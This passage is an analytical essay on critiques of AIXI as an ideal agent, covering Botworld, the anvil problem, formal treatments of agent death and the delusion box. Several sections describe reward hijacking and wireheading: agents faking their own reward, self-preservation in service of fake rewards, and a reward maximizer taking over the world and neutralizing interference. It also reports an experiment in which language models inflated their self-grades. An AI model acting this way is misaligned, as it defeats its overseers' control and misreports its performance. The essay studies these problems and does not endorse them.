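Soares wrote a small program that does this. Suppose that Rob runs AIXItl instead, receiving percepts through the input register and sending actions through the output register. Even if the robots repeat the game indefinitely, giving AIXItl unlimited time to learn the rules, it never gets the $100, because it chooses only what goes into the output register and Omega requires a change in the others. AIXItl runs the same program on every step, and neither a larger version nor more training would change that. Soares says that even the full AIXI would fail in a Botworld that could somehow contain it.

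In Soares's game, whether the robot wins depends only on its program, since the same robot with the same computer can win with a different one. Its loss is therefore unlike that of a robot without wheels, which would lose with any program. This is why Soares sees the game as a challenge to AIXItl's optimality. Hutter presented AIXItl as superior to any other agent within the same limits of time and length, but Soares's small program is well within any generous limits and earns a hundred times as much as AIXItl.

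Soares has not found a mistake in Hutter's proof, though. The guarantee compares AIXItl only with programs that provably don't overestimate their rewards. It also assumes that an agent affects the world only through its actions, but Omega responds to the agent's code. The game therefore shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a physical AIXItl.

Readers of Soares's post proposed connecting AIXItl's output to its own registers. Soares replied that the machine might then stop following AIXI's equation after one step, so none of the theorems would apply to it. One reader proposed a cleverer plan, in which AIXItl's action would be a complete program. The robot would back up AIXItl, run the program, and then restore AIXItl from the backup. This seems to answer the literal claim that AIXItl can't play the game, since it could now choose the program that Omega wants to see. But as the reader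 acknowledged, AIXItl would not know that the robot contained AIXItl or that anything depended on the backup. The human designer, rather than AIXItl, would have understood the robot's situation.

A second game doesn't depend on reading code. Rob and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can also exploit a cooperating Omega, which gives Rob 3 and Omega nothing, but working out how takes a lot of computation. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Heavy computation warms Rob up, and a suspicious Omega defects whenever it detects the heat, so Rob should cooperate without thinking too hard. AIXItl can't, because it runs through a vast number of programs on every step, so it gets 1 point instead of 2. A reader objected that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares answered that human failings are no reason to stop caring about a problem, and that an ideal artificial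 agent should be able to win this game.

Soares agrees that AIXItl would do well outside Botworld, where it could write the winning program for Rob if asked. He also considers the suggestion that AIXI should serve only as a yardstick, with real agents scored by how close they come to an AIXI outside the world. He answers that the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence also assumes a separate agent, so it doesn't directly apply to Rob.

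### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth doesn't see why critics find such games so interesting. He thinks situations like Omega's inspection almost never arise in practice, and he finds even the heat example far-fetched. For comparison, he imagines a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail because they can't control individual neurons, though at best they could direct their attention to one kind of thought or another. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by letting it choose some of its own computations as well as its outward actions.

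Wyeth also thinks an adversary would usually care about what an agent does, not how its code looks. Such an adversary would probably have to simulate the agent. If it instead uses the code without running it, Wyeth says, that is an engineering problem, and the designers should protect the code with good security and cryptography.

Behind this reply is his distinction between three kinds of theory:

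- **Action theory** asks which action is best for a decision maker whose inner workings don't matter. Economics and reinforcement learning use it. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth writes that AIXI is arguably the general solution.
- **Policy theory** asks which policy is best when the environment may know something about the policy. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to take that box and leave another. Wyeth thinks that nobody has found a general solution.
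- **Agent theory** asks what kind of agent is best to build, given that it will be a physical thing in a particular world. On a general solution, Wyeth writes "Not in the least, no."

Wyeth doubts that agent theory will ever have an answer as general as AIXI. He says the best thing to build depends on the details of the world and may not be intelligent. If a flood is coming, for example, it might be a boat. He would start from action theory and correct for its assumptions where they fail.

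The sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, defends this order of work. A useful theory should depend little on arbitrary choices in its definitions, let agents built on it learn what the designers left open, and have a smooth version that programmers can optimize as they do neural networks. Wyeth judges that action theory best meets these criteria. He knows of no practical application of policy theory, and he expects the best agent for one simulated universe to be quite different from the best agent for another. He accepts that anything people build will be embedded. He also warns that his judgment may be biased, because he fears that the situation can't be won if he is wrong.

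The reply about rarity has some force against the approximation claim. If real agents hardly ever meet an Omega, a failure in Omega's game is weak evidence about whether coming closer to AIXI improves them. But the comparison with the brain scan may understate the problem, because a program is much easier to copy and read than a brain. Rarity also doesn't support a claim that AIXI is optimal in all cases, since one counterexample refutes it. Soares had already granted that his scenarios may be rare.

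Calling the inspection an engineering matter does not help the reduction claim, which was that only computational problems remain. Deciding what a machine should reveal about its own code is not a matter of computing power. Wyeth notes that the more basic of his three theories are mainly about how to build an AI, while AIXI solves only the simplest of the three. This is a good defense of AIXI as a theory of action, but it leaves open most of what a builder would need to know.

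Some people also doubt that the theories answer separate questions. On a view like Wyeth's, betraying a partner can be the right action even though the right policy is to be someone who cooperates, because which action is right and which policy is right are different questions. A later post, *Coherent care*, argues against reconciling the two verdicts this way. If its argument succeeds, AIXI's answer about which action is right might be wrong as well as incomplete.

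### Bennett on software and hardware

Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the idea of intelligent software in general. His *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that AI researchers have replaced Descartes's mind and body with software and hardware. He writes a system's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. Because what happens in the world depends on both f₁ and f₂, Bennett says a claim that some piece of software is the most intelligent is subjective until someone specifies the interpreter.

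His main evidence is a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter about the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes the number of errors in pure prediction by at most a constant, but it can matter much more for an agent that acts. AIXI gets the highest score on the Legg-Hutter measure if both use the same reference machine, but it may not if they use different ones.

Bennett proposes describing the agent as part of its environment. He begins with the possible states of the environment and treats a program as the set of states in which it is true. A body is a limited vocabulary of such programs. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, an agent should prefer the "weakest", which rules out the fewest possibilities, over the one with the shortest description. He reports experiments in which weak policies generalized at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones. Reaching his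 upper bound on intelligence would require searching infinitely many vocabularies, so his ideal cannot be built either.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one about hardware. AIXI's reference machine is a yardstick for simplicity, not the computer AIXI runs on. Two computers that correctly followed AIXI's equation with the same reference machine would choose the same actions. Bennett calls his use of the notation very informal, and his own optimality result assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which can be disputed just as the choice of reference machine can. But he is right that "the best agent" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the yardstick, even for an agent outside its world.

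### Which claims the critics deny

All of these critics reject the reduction claim, that only computational problems remain once we have AIXI. Yudkowsky, Demski and Garrabrant think the problem of an agent inside its world would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. Bensinger thinks such an agent needs a new kind of hypothesis, and Soares thinks it needs a way to reason about its own code. Bennett thinks researchers can't compare agents objectively until they stop treating software as separate from the world.

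The critics disagree more about the approximation claim. Bensinger denies it for physical agents, because closer approximations would inherit AIXI's fixed link between world and experience. Soares denies that it holds in every case, though he expects a good approximation of AIXI to be very competent. Yudkowsky, Demski and Garrabrant give reasons to doubt AIXI as a guide to embedded agents, but these don't show that closer approximations would perform worse. Bennett holds that the claim has no objective meaning without an interpreter.

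Only Bennett denies the definition claim, because he thinks AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of reference machine. The MIRI critics largely accept AIXI as an account of an agent separate from its world. Even Bensinger grants that Solomonoff induction would be the best way for an immortal, unchanging reasoner with unlimited computing power to predict computable data. He denies that this makes it the ideal for reasoners that can break.

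## Would a physical AIXI drop the anvil on itself?

Hutter thinks it would not. According to Wyeth's account of their conversations, Hutter has always answered the anvil puzzle by arguing that people who believed mind and body are separate mostly got along fine, so a wrong theory of the self need not lead AIXI to destroy itself.

In a comment on Bensinger's essay, Wyeth says Hutter expects AIXI to learn about its robot body by observing it. A person writing a note sees their hand, the pen and the words as they appear. A robot's camera would likewise show AIXI what happens when it acts, and AIXI would model the robot from those images, as it models everything else it sees. The model might leave out only the hardware that produces and stores AIXI's choices, which is the part the anvil would hit.

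### Pain and supervision

One of Wyeth's readers objected that people felt pain when they damaged their bodies, whatever they believed about souls, and asked what AIXI would have instead. Another pointed out that people who can't feel pain do make mistakes like dropping an anvil on themselves. They poke themselves in the eye, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until they lose it.

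Wyeth proposes giving AIXI something like pain. Its designers have to choose a source of reward anyway, so they could add sensors that lower the reward whenever the robot is at risk of harm. They wouldn't have to explain to AIXI what its body is, because it could receive the signals long before it understood them and learn to avoid whatever set them off. Wyeth adds that, without such signals, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware.

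This seems to concede that human dualists needed pain to stay intact. The answer also leaves AIXI's hypothesis class unchanged, and Bensinger had already argued that training can't reliably make up for what that class lacks. He imagines a robot that rescues mountain climbers. Its trainers can't punish it for going near cliffs, because it has to work near them, and they can't punish it for falling, because the first fall destroys it. They can punish it a little for each step towards the edge, but small punishments don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

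Suppose each of the last five steps reduces AIXI's reward by 1 unit, and AIXI assigns a 1% chance to getting an extra unit at the bottom in each of the next 10,000 cycles. Jumping then loses 5 units and gains an expected 100. To deter AIXI reliably, the trainers might need it to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could get in the rest of its life. They would also have to make it believe in this punishment even though nobody would ever deliver it.

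Bensinger also worries that AIXI would notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button. Wyeth's sensors address this because they work when nobody is around. They help less with dangers that the designers didn't foresee or that kill without hurting first.

One reader replied to Bensinger that children are no better, and that the reader's own kids would have been maimed or killed by this sort of mistake if nobody had watched them. Bensinger agreed that understanding its own physical nature is not enough to keep an agent safe. He also said that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts off without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

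### How AIXI could represent death

The specialists who commented on Bensinger's essay in 2014 thought that AIXI's hypotheses already covered death. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving the same observation, such as blackness, forever with a fixed reward. That reward could be neutral or the worst possible. AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable version of this, including one in which the blackness begins when the anvil lands.

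The agent with two buttons shows how this could work. Add a third program, R, under which the left button pays 1 as usual, but the first press of the right button permanently ends all rewards. Suppose the agent gives P a probability of 50%, Q 10% and R 40%. Pressing right first now has an expected total of 2.2, compared with 3 for pressing left every time, so the agent doesn't press the right button. Under R, it still assumes that it will go on choosing the best button until the end, but this does no harm because no button pays anything after the right button is pressed.

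For total destruction, the specialist has a good answer to the charge that AIXI cannot represent losing its own policy. AIXI can't describe the event correctly, but it can give it the right value. The answer doesn't cover a blow that leaves the robot running but acting foolishly, because the outcome then depends heavily on what is choosing the actions.

The harder question is how much weight AIXI would give to programs like R, and Bensinger expects very little. In his dialogue, Xia points out that a Solomonoff inductor that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well predict 2 and then endless zeros. Bensinger replies that the robot's life before the anvil will be a complicated mix of rewards and punishments in which every bad spell has ended, not a countdown. He thinks the simplest program that fits such a life is very unlikely to predict that the next bad spell will last forever.

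Another specialist pointed to programs that stop producing output, either because they halt or because they loop forever, and interpreted them as AIXI's belief in death. The specialist estimated that AIXI initially gives death at cycle t a probability of about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. Because round numbers have short programs, AIXI would initially assign a higher probability to death at cycle 1,000,000 than at cycle 738,214, regardless of any anvil. The specialist thought that suitable experience could push the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, and said this was worth formally proving or disproving.

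Bensinger objects that a halting program describes the end of everything, whereas a person can imagine the world going on without them. The difference would matter to an agent with goals for the world after its death. AIXI maximizes only its own rewards, so either description is adequate for choosing its actions.

The specialists' simplest reply is that any learner can make a fatal first mistake. AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might a person, and the risk doesn't depend on whether the learner knows its own algorithm. The specialist who made this point added that AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, so it might be easier to raise than a human teenager. Bensinger answers that a newborn would drop the anvil for lack of data, while AIXI would drop it because of a bias in its prior, which he doubts more experience would correct.

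One of his readers described a case where AIXI might learn from partial losses to avoid destroying itself completely. Imagine an AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities, which share everything they record. If it destroys one machine, it can no longer see or do anything in that city. After a few such losses, a fairly simple rule would predict that destroying the last machine would leave it unable to see or do anything anywhere. Another reader asked why AIXI should mind that. Presumably it would mind if each lost machine had been earning rewards. A robot with a single computer couldn't learn this way, because it wouldn't survive its first loss.

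### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a formal theory of AIXI's death, defined as AIXI receiving no more percepts and therefore taking no more actions. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs that fit the history never print another percept. If the probabilities after an action add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues treat the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that the action will kill it.

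This requires a small change to the equation. The one-line version excludes any program that stops before the horizon, even if it produced rewards before then. Martin and colleagues use a later version that adds up the rewards cycle by cycle and so includes those early ones. Critics often complain that AIXI assumes it will keep choosing until its horizon, but Wyeth suggests this complaint may apply only to the one-line version.

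Martin and colleagues prove that a reward maximizer treats missing probability exactly like a permanent state that gives a reward of 0 in every cycle. The designers don't have to write this zero into the agent, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the total reward.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, because the value of death stays fixed at zero. An environment that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call "perilous" in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* can serve as an example. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. Rewards in the first cycle count for a half, those in the second for a quarter, and so on.

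Always acting safely is worth 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1. The dangerous course also halves the chance of survival in every cycle, so it is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. Now lower both rewards by 3, so that the safe action pays −2 and the dangerous one −1:

| Rewards | Always safe | Always dangerous | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; death counts as 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −2 and −1; death still counts as 0 | −2 | −1/3 | Dangerous |
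| −2 and −1; death counts as −3 | −2 | −7/3 | Safe |

In the middle row, the agent loses at least 1 per cycle while alive and nothing once dead, so it does better by dying. The last row lowers the value of death along with everything else, so the agent becomes careful again.

Martin and colleagues prove the general pattern for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent will not take an action that means certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent will take it. They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

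Hutter said in 2012 that whether AIXI would kill itself depends on whether its upbringing led it to expect heaven (the maximum reward forever) or hell (the minimum reward forever). The result about positive and negative rewards fits this answer, because an agent that expects its percepts to stop gets zero reward forever, which is hell if its other rewards are positive and heaven if they are negative. Upbringing still matters for the agent in the puzzle, which expects percepts to continue after the anvil falls.

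Unlike the agent in those two theorems, AIXI has to learn what kills it, and it treats each cycle it survives as evidence that it is safe, even when it isn't. Every risky environment has a safe twin in which a percept always comes, with the same relative probabilities for what that percept will be. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of death in every cycle, and AIXI begins by giving it and its twin equal weight. Its estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle is then 5%. After it has survived 20 cycles, the risky environment's share of the weight has fallen to about 11% and the estimate to about 1%. Nothing AIXI experiences could shift the odds between the two toward the risky environment, because only its own death would be evidence for that environment over its twin.

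Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of dying from the actions it actually takes goes to zero in the long run, however risky those actions are. But it may keep believing that actions it avoids are deadly. For example, an AIXI that never goes near a cliff gets no evidence about whether a jump would kill it. By the same reasoning, a robot that has always kept away from falling anvils might stay cautious, while one that has survived several near misses would become less cautious.

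These theorems assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, but a world that contains the computer running AIXI is not. Interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death is also open to doubt. In the paper with the perilous environment, Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. A program that loops forever has failed to make a prediction, which is different from predicting death. They know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They prove that when rewards are not negative, a standard way of calculating value under ignorance gives the same result as counting death as zero. AIXI's behavior therefore can't settle which interpretation is right. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI can act sensibly about death if it expects its percepts to stop, but nobody has shown that it would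 expect an anvil to stop them.

### Wyeth's amended AIXI

Wyeth did not accept Hutter's argument at first. They disagreed for some time before finding that they had slightly different ideas of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. The original definition doesn't need to cover this case because nothing in Hutter's model can interfere with AIXI's actions, but the case does arise once engineers put electrodes into the robot's brain.

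In one version, AIXI records the actions that actually happened and makes the best choice from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The watcher learns nothing from the friend's bad moves about whether the game can interfere with the player.

In the other version, AIXI ignores the record and keeps only the percepts. It works out from the beginning what it would have chosen in each cycle and treats those choices as its past actions. Wyeth prefers this version, which changes what AIXI can learn. Suppose AIXI would have chosen to raise the left arm, but a current through the electrodes makes the robot raise the right arm and spill a drink, which loses it some reward. An AIXI that keeps the record finds "right arm" in it and sees the right arm go up, so it has nothing to explain. The amended AIXI works out that it chose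 the left arm but sees the right arm go up, so the programs that still fit are those in which something, such as the current, changed the movement.

Wyeth proves a theorem about this. Let f be a rule for how tampering turns each chosen action into the one that happens, and let μ be the environment. Write μ_f for an environment that works like μ except that f is built into it, like a game in which the buttons sometimes do the wrong thing. Then:

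```
V(amended AIXI with its actions corrupted by f, μ)  =  V(ordinary AIXI, μ_f)
```

Here V is the expected total reward, as before. Every sequence of percepts also has the same probability in both cases, which is a stronger result. This holds because the amended AIXI chooses using only its percepts and never looks at the corrupted actions, so it makes no difference whether the corruption takes place in its brain or in the world. If f and μ are computable, μ_f is already in AIXI's hypothesis class, so the amended AIXI will cope with tampering exactly as well as ordinary AIXI copes with faulty buttons.

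This largely answers the complaint that AIXI can represent damage to its arms but not to the part that chooses. AIXI can treat itself as still choosing well while something else happens, so it doesn't have to represent the damage as damage to its choosing. But the theorem assumes that AIXI receives and remembers its percepts correctly and can still calculate what it would have chosen. Damage that corrupts the robot's memories, which Bensinger also worries about, violates that assumption.

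Wyeth applies the theorem to the anvil by adding a training stage. Before giving AIXI powerful limbs, engineers would show it data about the outside world and tamper with its brain in harmless ways. AIXI would learn that the interference follows the same physics as everything else, a hypothesis that a short program can express. The same physics implies that dropping an anvil on itself would corrupt every later action, perhaps with a reward of zero forever, so Wyeth concludes that AIXI would strongly prefer not to try it.

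This last step rests on an argument from simplicity that seems plausible but is not a theorem. Wyeth says the argument is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. A weaker machine that gained computing power might judge its earlier choices to be mistakes and treat them as corrupted. It might then seek still more computing power to prevent such corruption, but Wyeth could not prove this. A reader observed that a machine may find it much harder to predict the effects of an upgrade than of damage, and Wyeth agreed that the question is open. The amended AIXI can also learn about its own brain only by seeing the effects of interference, so it might see computers and never infer that it is running on one. Wyeth accepts that the version that keeps the record of its actions may eventually destroy itself.

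### Would AIXI decide that its choices do nothing?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected a different failure. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would learn too much about its computer for its own good. He puts the computer in an indestructible box, so that no anvil can hurt it, and connects it to the world by one input wire and one output wire. He then compares two models that the agent might learn:

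- **Model 1:** the agent's choices set the signal on the output wire, and physics governs everything else.
- **Model 2:** physics governs everything, including the computer, and the world ignores the agent's choices.

Both models fit the data perfectly, because the signal the agent chooses is the same one the computer's physical workings put on the wire. But Model 1 also has to specify which wire the choices control and how. Christiano supposes this takes 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 about 2^10,000 times the weight of Model 1.

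Christiano thinks other models would keep the agent from acting on Model 1 by default, even though Model 2 gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. One such model matches Model 2 except that a particular string of 19 bits brings a huge reward. This model is silly, but it is much shorter than Model 1, so the agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to the next silly model. Christiano expects the real behavior to be just as erratic, though less tidy. If the agent did somehow settle on Model 1, it would face the anvil puzzle again, because it would see no connection between its choices and the computer.

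Wyeth replies that AIXI doesn't have to explain its own actions, because Hutter's definition gives them to every program as input. As long as the robot's movements match AIXI's record of its choices, Wyeth says, those choices explain the movements more simply than any physical account of the computer. He also expects the models in which choices don't matter to cancel out when AIXI compares actions. One of Christiano's readers had argued similarly that for every model in which a string brings a reward, there is another, apparently just as simple, in which the same string brings a loss.

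Wyeth is right about the definition, but this may not be enough. Model 2 doesn't need extra bits to specify the actions either, because the physics that explains the percepts also produces the actions. Model 1 needs its extra bits to connect the choices to the wire. A better reply is that exact AIXI is incomputable, so no program can simulate a computer that runs it, and Model 2 isn't in AIXI's hypothesis class.

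That reply doesn't cover approximations of AIXI, which Christiano was writing about. For an approximation, Model 2 does exist, but the machine can't fully simulate itself to check it. Christiano acknowledges that this might save the agent, because it could verify Model 1's predictions about the output wire in almost every cycle and Model 2's in only a few, and so keep believing in its own influence. He considers it fragile to rely on an AI's failure to realize something, especially if the AI can watch its own hardware at work.

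Also, nobody has proved that the strange models cancel, or that they don't. Model 2 does cancel, since it gives all actions the same value. But if the model with the lucky string is 1,000 bits longer than Model 2, it has 2^9,000 times the weight of Model 1. Its opposite would then have to match it almost perfectly, and how closely they match depends on the reference machine.

Christiano's worry applies more directly to joint AIXI, a variant studied by Wyeth and Hutter. Joint AIXI predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so its actions are no longer free. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails. Wyeth and Hutter considered a very simple environment in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, and proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. But they had to let an adversary pick the actions, and they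 don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also proved that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken.

### Does answering the puzzle concede that it is fair?

In May 2025, when Wyeth announced his paper with Hutter on embeddedness failures, he wrote that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky's claim that it would sooner or later drop the anvil on itself is therefore a conjecture, as is Hutter's confident view that it wouldn't. The theorems cover an agent that already knows what will kill it and an agent whose actions go wrong while its memory and reasoning stay intact, but not a robot that is still learning what an anvil would do to it.

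Such a robot's behavior seems to depend on how its designers set it up. Without pain signals or supervision, it would have little reason to expect an anvil to end its rewards, so the critics' prediction looks reasonable. Given positive rewards, pain sensors, Wyeth's amendment and a careful upbringing, it would probably leave the anvil alone, at least if it approximated AIXI very well.

Hutter and his colleagues could have refused the question, since AIXI is a definition and has no body to damage. By answering it, they accept that it is fair to ask what a physical AIXI would do, but not that the definition is wrong. Ordinary AIXI is even the standard in Wyeth's theorem, which shows that the amended agent does as well as AIXI would with faulty buttons.

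The answers count more against the claim that only computational problems remain. Wyeth had to decide what AIXI should believe about actions it didn't choose, which the original definition leaves unspecified. He also had to propose a training program, and somebody would still have to decide which dangers should cause AIXI pain. Running Hutter's equation on an infinitely fast computer would not have removed the need for these decisions.

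## What the delusion box shows about an ideal reward maximizer

An infinitely fast computer would not solve the delusion box problem either. Ring and Orseau work within Hutter's framework and study agents that no computer could run, because only such an agent is certain to find the best strategy. In the basic version of their puzzle, nothing in the environment can damage the agent, so the reply that nobody meant to build AIXI does not answer their argument.

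### Four agents that differ only in their goals

Ring and Orseau define one general agent and vary its goal. Where AIXI adds up rewards, the general agent adds up the values of a utility function, which gives every history a number, and a second function sets how much each future step counts. The rest works as in AIXI. With rewards as the utility and the universal prior as its starting probabilities, the general agent is AIXI. Ring and Orseau compare four versions:

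| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Replaces every reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as soon as possible, judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
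| Knowledge-seeking | The range of possible environments it has ruled out by some distant step | Doesn't use it consistently |

A reward maximizer will use the delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r its average reward per step without the box. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Ignoring the box has an expected reward of at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without one. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), or about 71% if r is 0.6. It might well switch earlier, since the first estimate is a lower bound and the second an upper bound.

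The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the box can display success in 3 steps and real success takes 10, the shortcut is worth 128 times as much, so the agent takes it even if it gives the box less than a 1% chance of existing. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a sequence it wrote itself is easier to predict than the world.

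The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite interest, because a box it has programmed returns only what it already knows. Once it is sure the box exists, it can learn more only by letting real observations through.

The reward maximizer can change the reward and leave the rest of the percept alone, so it still sees the world clearly. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this self-blinding is closer to human drug use.

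Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems, though they give proofs where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) agrees that the arguments about the three agents that use the box are not complete proofs, despite their formal style. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to be as confident in the box as the argument requires, but they don't show that AIXI would explore that much. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent also covers only a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, though they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

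### A hundred steps with the box

Suppose a reward maximizer has 100 steps to live, honest work pays 0.6 a step, and the box pays 1. If the box is harmless, honest work brings 60 and the box brings 100. Now suppose that an agent that only enjoys the box neglects its own upkeep, breaks down after 50 steps of neglect, and gets nothing afterwards. The box then brings only 50, and honest work is better. Two further plans are worth adding:

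| Plan | Total if the box is harmless | Total if 50 steps of neglect destroy the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work for all 100 steps | 60 | 60 |
| Use the box and do nothing else | 100 | 50 |
| Work for 50 steps, then use the box for 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Use the box and keep up the maintenance | 100 | 100 |

Hutter argued in 2012 that an AIXI robot would probably not hack its reward, because it would die if it did. His argument rests on comparing the top two plans in the right-hand column. He ended the remark by referring readers to Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite.

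His answer depends on the numbers. AIXI values fake rewards as much as real ones, so it avoids the box only if it expects tampering to shorten its life enough to reduce its total reward. In this example, using the box would have to lead to its destruction before step 60. If the agent assigns probability p to being destroyed by neglect at step 50, the expected reward from using the box is 100 − 50p, which is more than 60 unless p is at least 80%.

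The agent also has better options than the two Hutter compared. It can work without the box while it still has a future to protect, then switch to the box near the end. Or it can do both at once, faking its reward while it charges its battery, because using the box leaves it free to act on the inner environment in the same step.

Ring and Orseau take this further by putting the agent's code inside the environment, which can then rewrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code. With the box, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it only needs to plan how to keep it intact. They argue that the best reward maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Their argument covers a simple case, in which the environment can only replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always acts the same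 way and gets no reward, but they think the point is more general. Such a robot would take care of itself, as Hutter expected, but it would be protecting its supply of fake rewards, so its designers would have little reason to be pleased.

One of the AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's essay in 2014 accepted that hacking the reward is fine from AIXI's point of view, at least if the robot isn't destroyed soon afterwards. The specialist was more concerned with whether the designers could stay in control. At first they could, by punishing dangerous experiments and deceiving AIXI about their consequences, as adults do with children. AIXI isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy in every environment, and the specialist counted this as an advantage, because AIXI might settle on a view of the world that it never tests. But staying in control for a long time might be very hard.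 On this account, designers can rely on AIXI only while it is wrong about what would bring it the most reward, which fits poorly with treating it as an ideal agent.

Hutter has since been blunter. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) write that hijacking the reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". They describe an agent that takes over the world and neutralizes anyone who could interfere with its reward. They also say nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually degenerate into reward hijacking.

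### A small test with language models

Researchers often call this behavior wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the result. They assume that tampering always brings a reward of 1, that honest actions bring an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1, and that the agent can tamper in every state. An agent that chooses an honest action even once then loses at least 1 − r in reward, which is 0.4 in the example. The assumption that the agent can always tamper rules out the case Hutter had in mind, because an agent that has broken down can no longer tamper.

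They then tested the idea on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news stories in one sentence, and each task had 500 rounds of training. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade was its reward. In another, it graded its answer but an external check set the reward. In the control, it gave no grade and the external check set the reward.

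The effect was clearest in Llama's summaries. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' actual score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were around 0.20. But part of the gap seems to be ordinary overconfidence. Models whose grades didn't count still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades did count. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, self-rewarded models overrated themselves by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

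This experiment is a weak test of Ring and Orseau's prediction. The experimenters gave the models control of the reward, so the models never had to discover a box. Unsurprisingly, the summaries stayed poor when nothing rewarded good ones. But the experiment does show that a learner without anything like AIXI's foresight can end up faking its reward if faking is easy enough.

### Is taking the box the right choice?

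A defender of AIXI has to say whether an ideal agent would use a harmless box, and either answer has a cost.

If the defender accepts that using the delusion box is optimal, the claim that AIXI correctly defines optimal behavior survives, because the definition concerns reward and AIXI gets as much of it as possible. But AIXI is then a standard of success at getting a signal. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has the same problem, because some of the environments in its sum contain delusion boxes. In those environments, the measure gives more credit to an agent that ignores its task and fakes its reward, which scores 1 per step, than to an agent that does the work, which scores 0.6.

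The designers of Hutter's elevator can stop it from trapping its passengers by penalizing the right things, but choosing a better reward doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box, because any reward reaches the agent as part of a percept, which the box can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter accept a similar point in their paper on value under ignorance, where they write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, no matter what form of reward it was given.

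If the defender instead says no, "optimal" must mean something other than getting the most reward, and the definition needs another goal. Many people will find this answer more natural. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the most pleasant delusions possible but makes them useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, but an agent that cares about the state of the world would stay out.

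I think the "yes" answer is correct about AIXI as Hutter defined it, but "no" is closer to what most people want from a standard of ideal behavior.

The delusion box shows that an agent can maximize reward without doing the task, even if it never makes a mistake in its reasoning. AIXI's behavior in the box is therefore not a failure to maximize reward.

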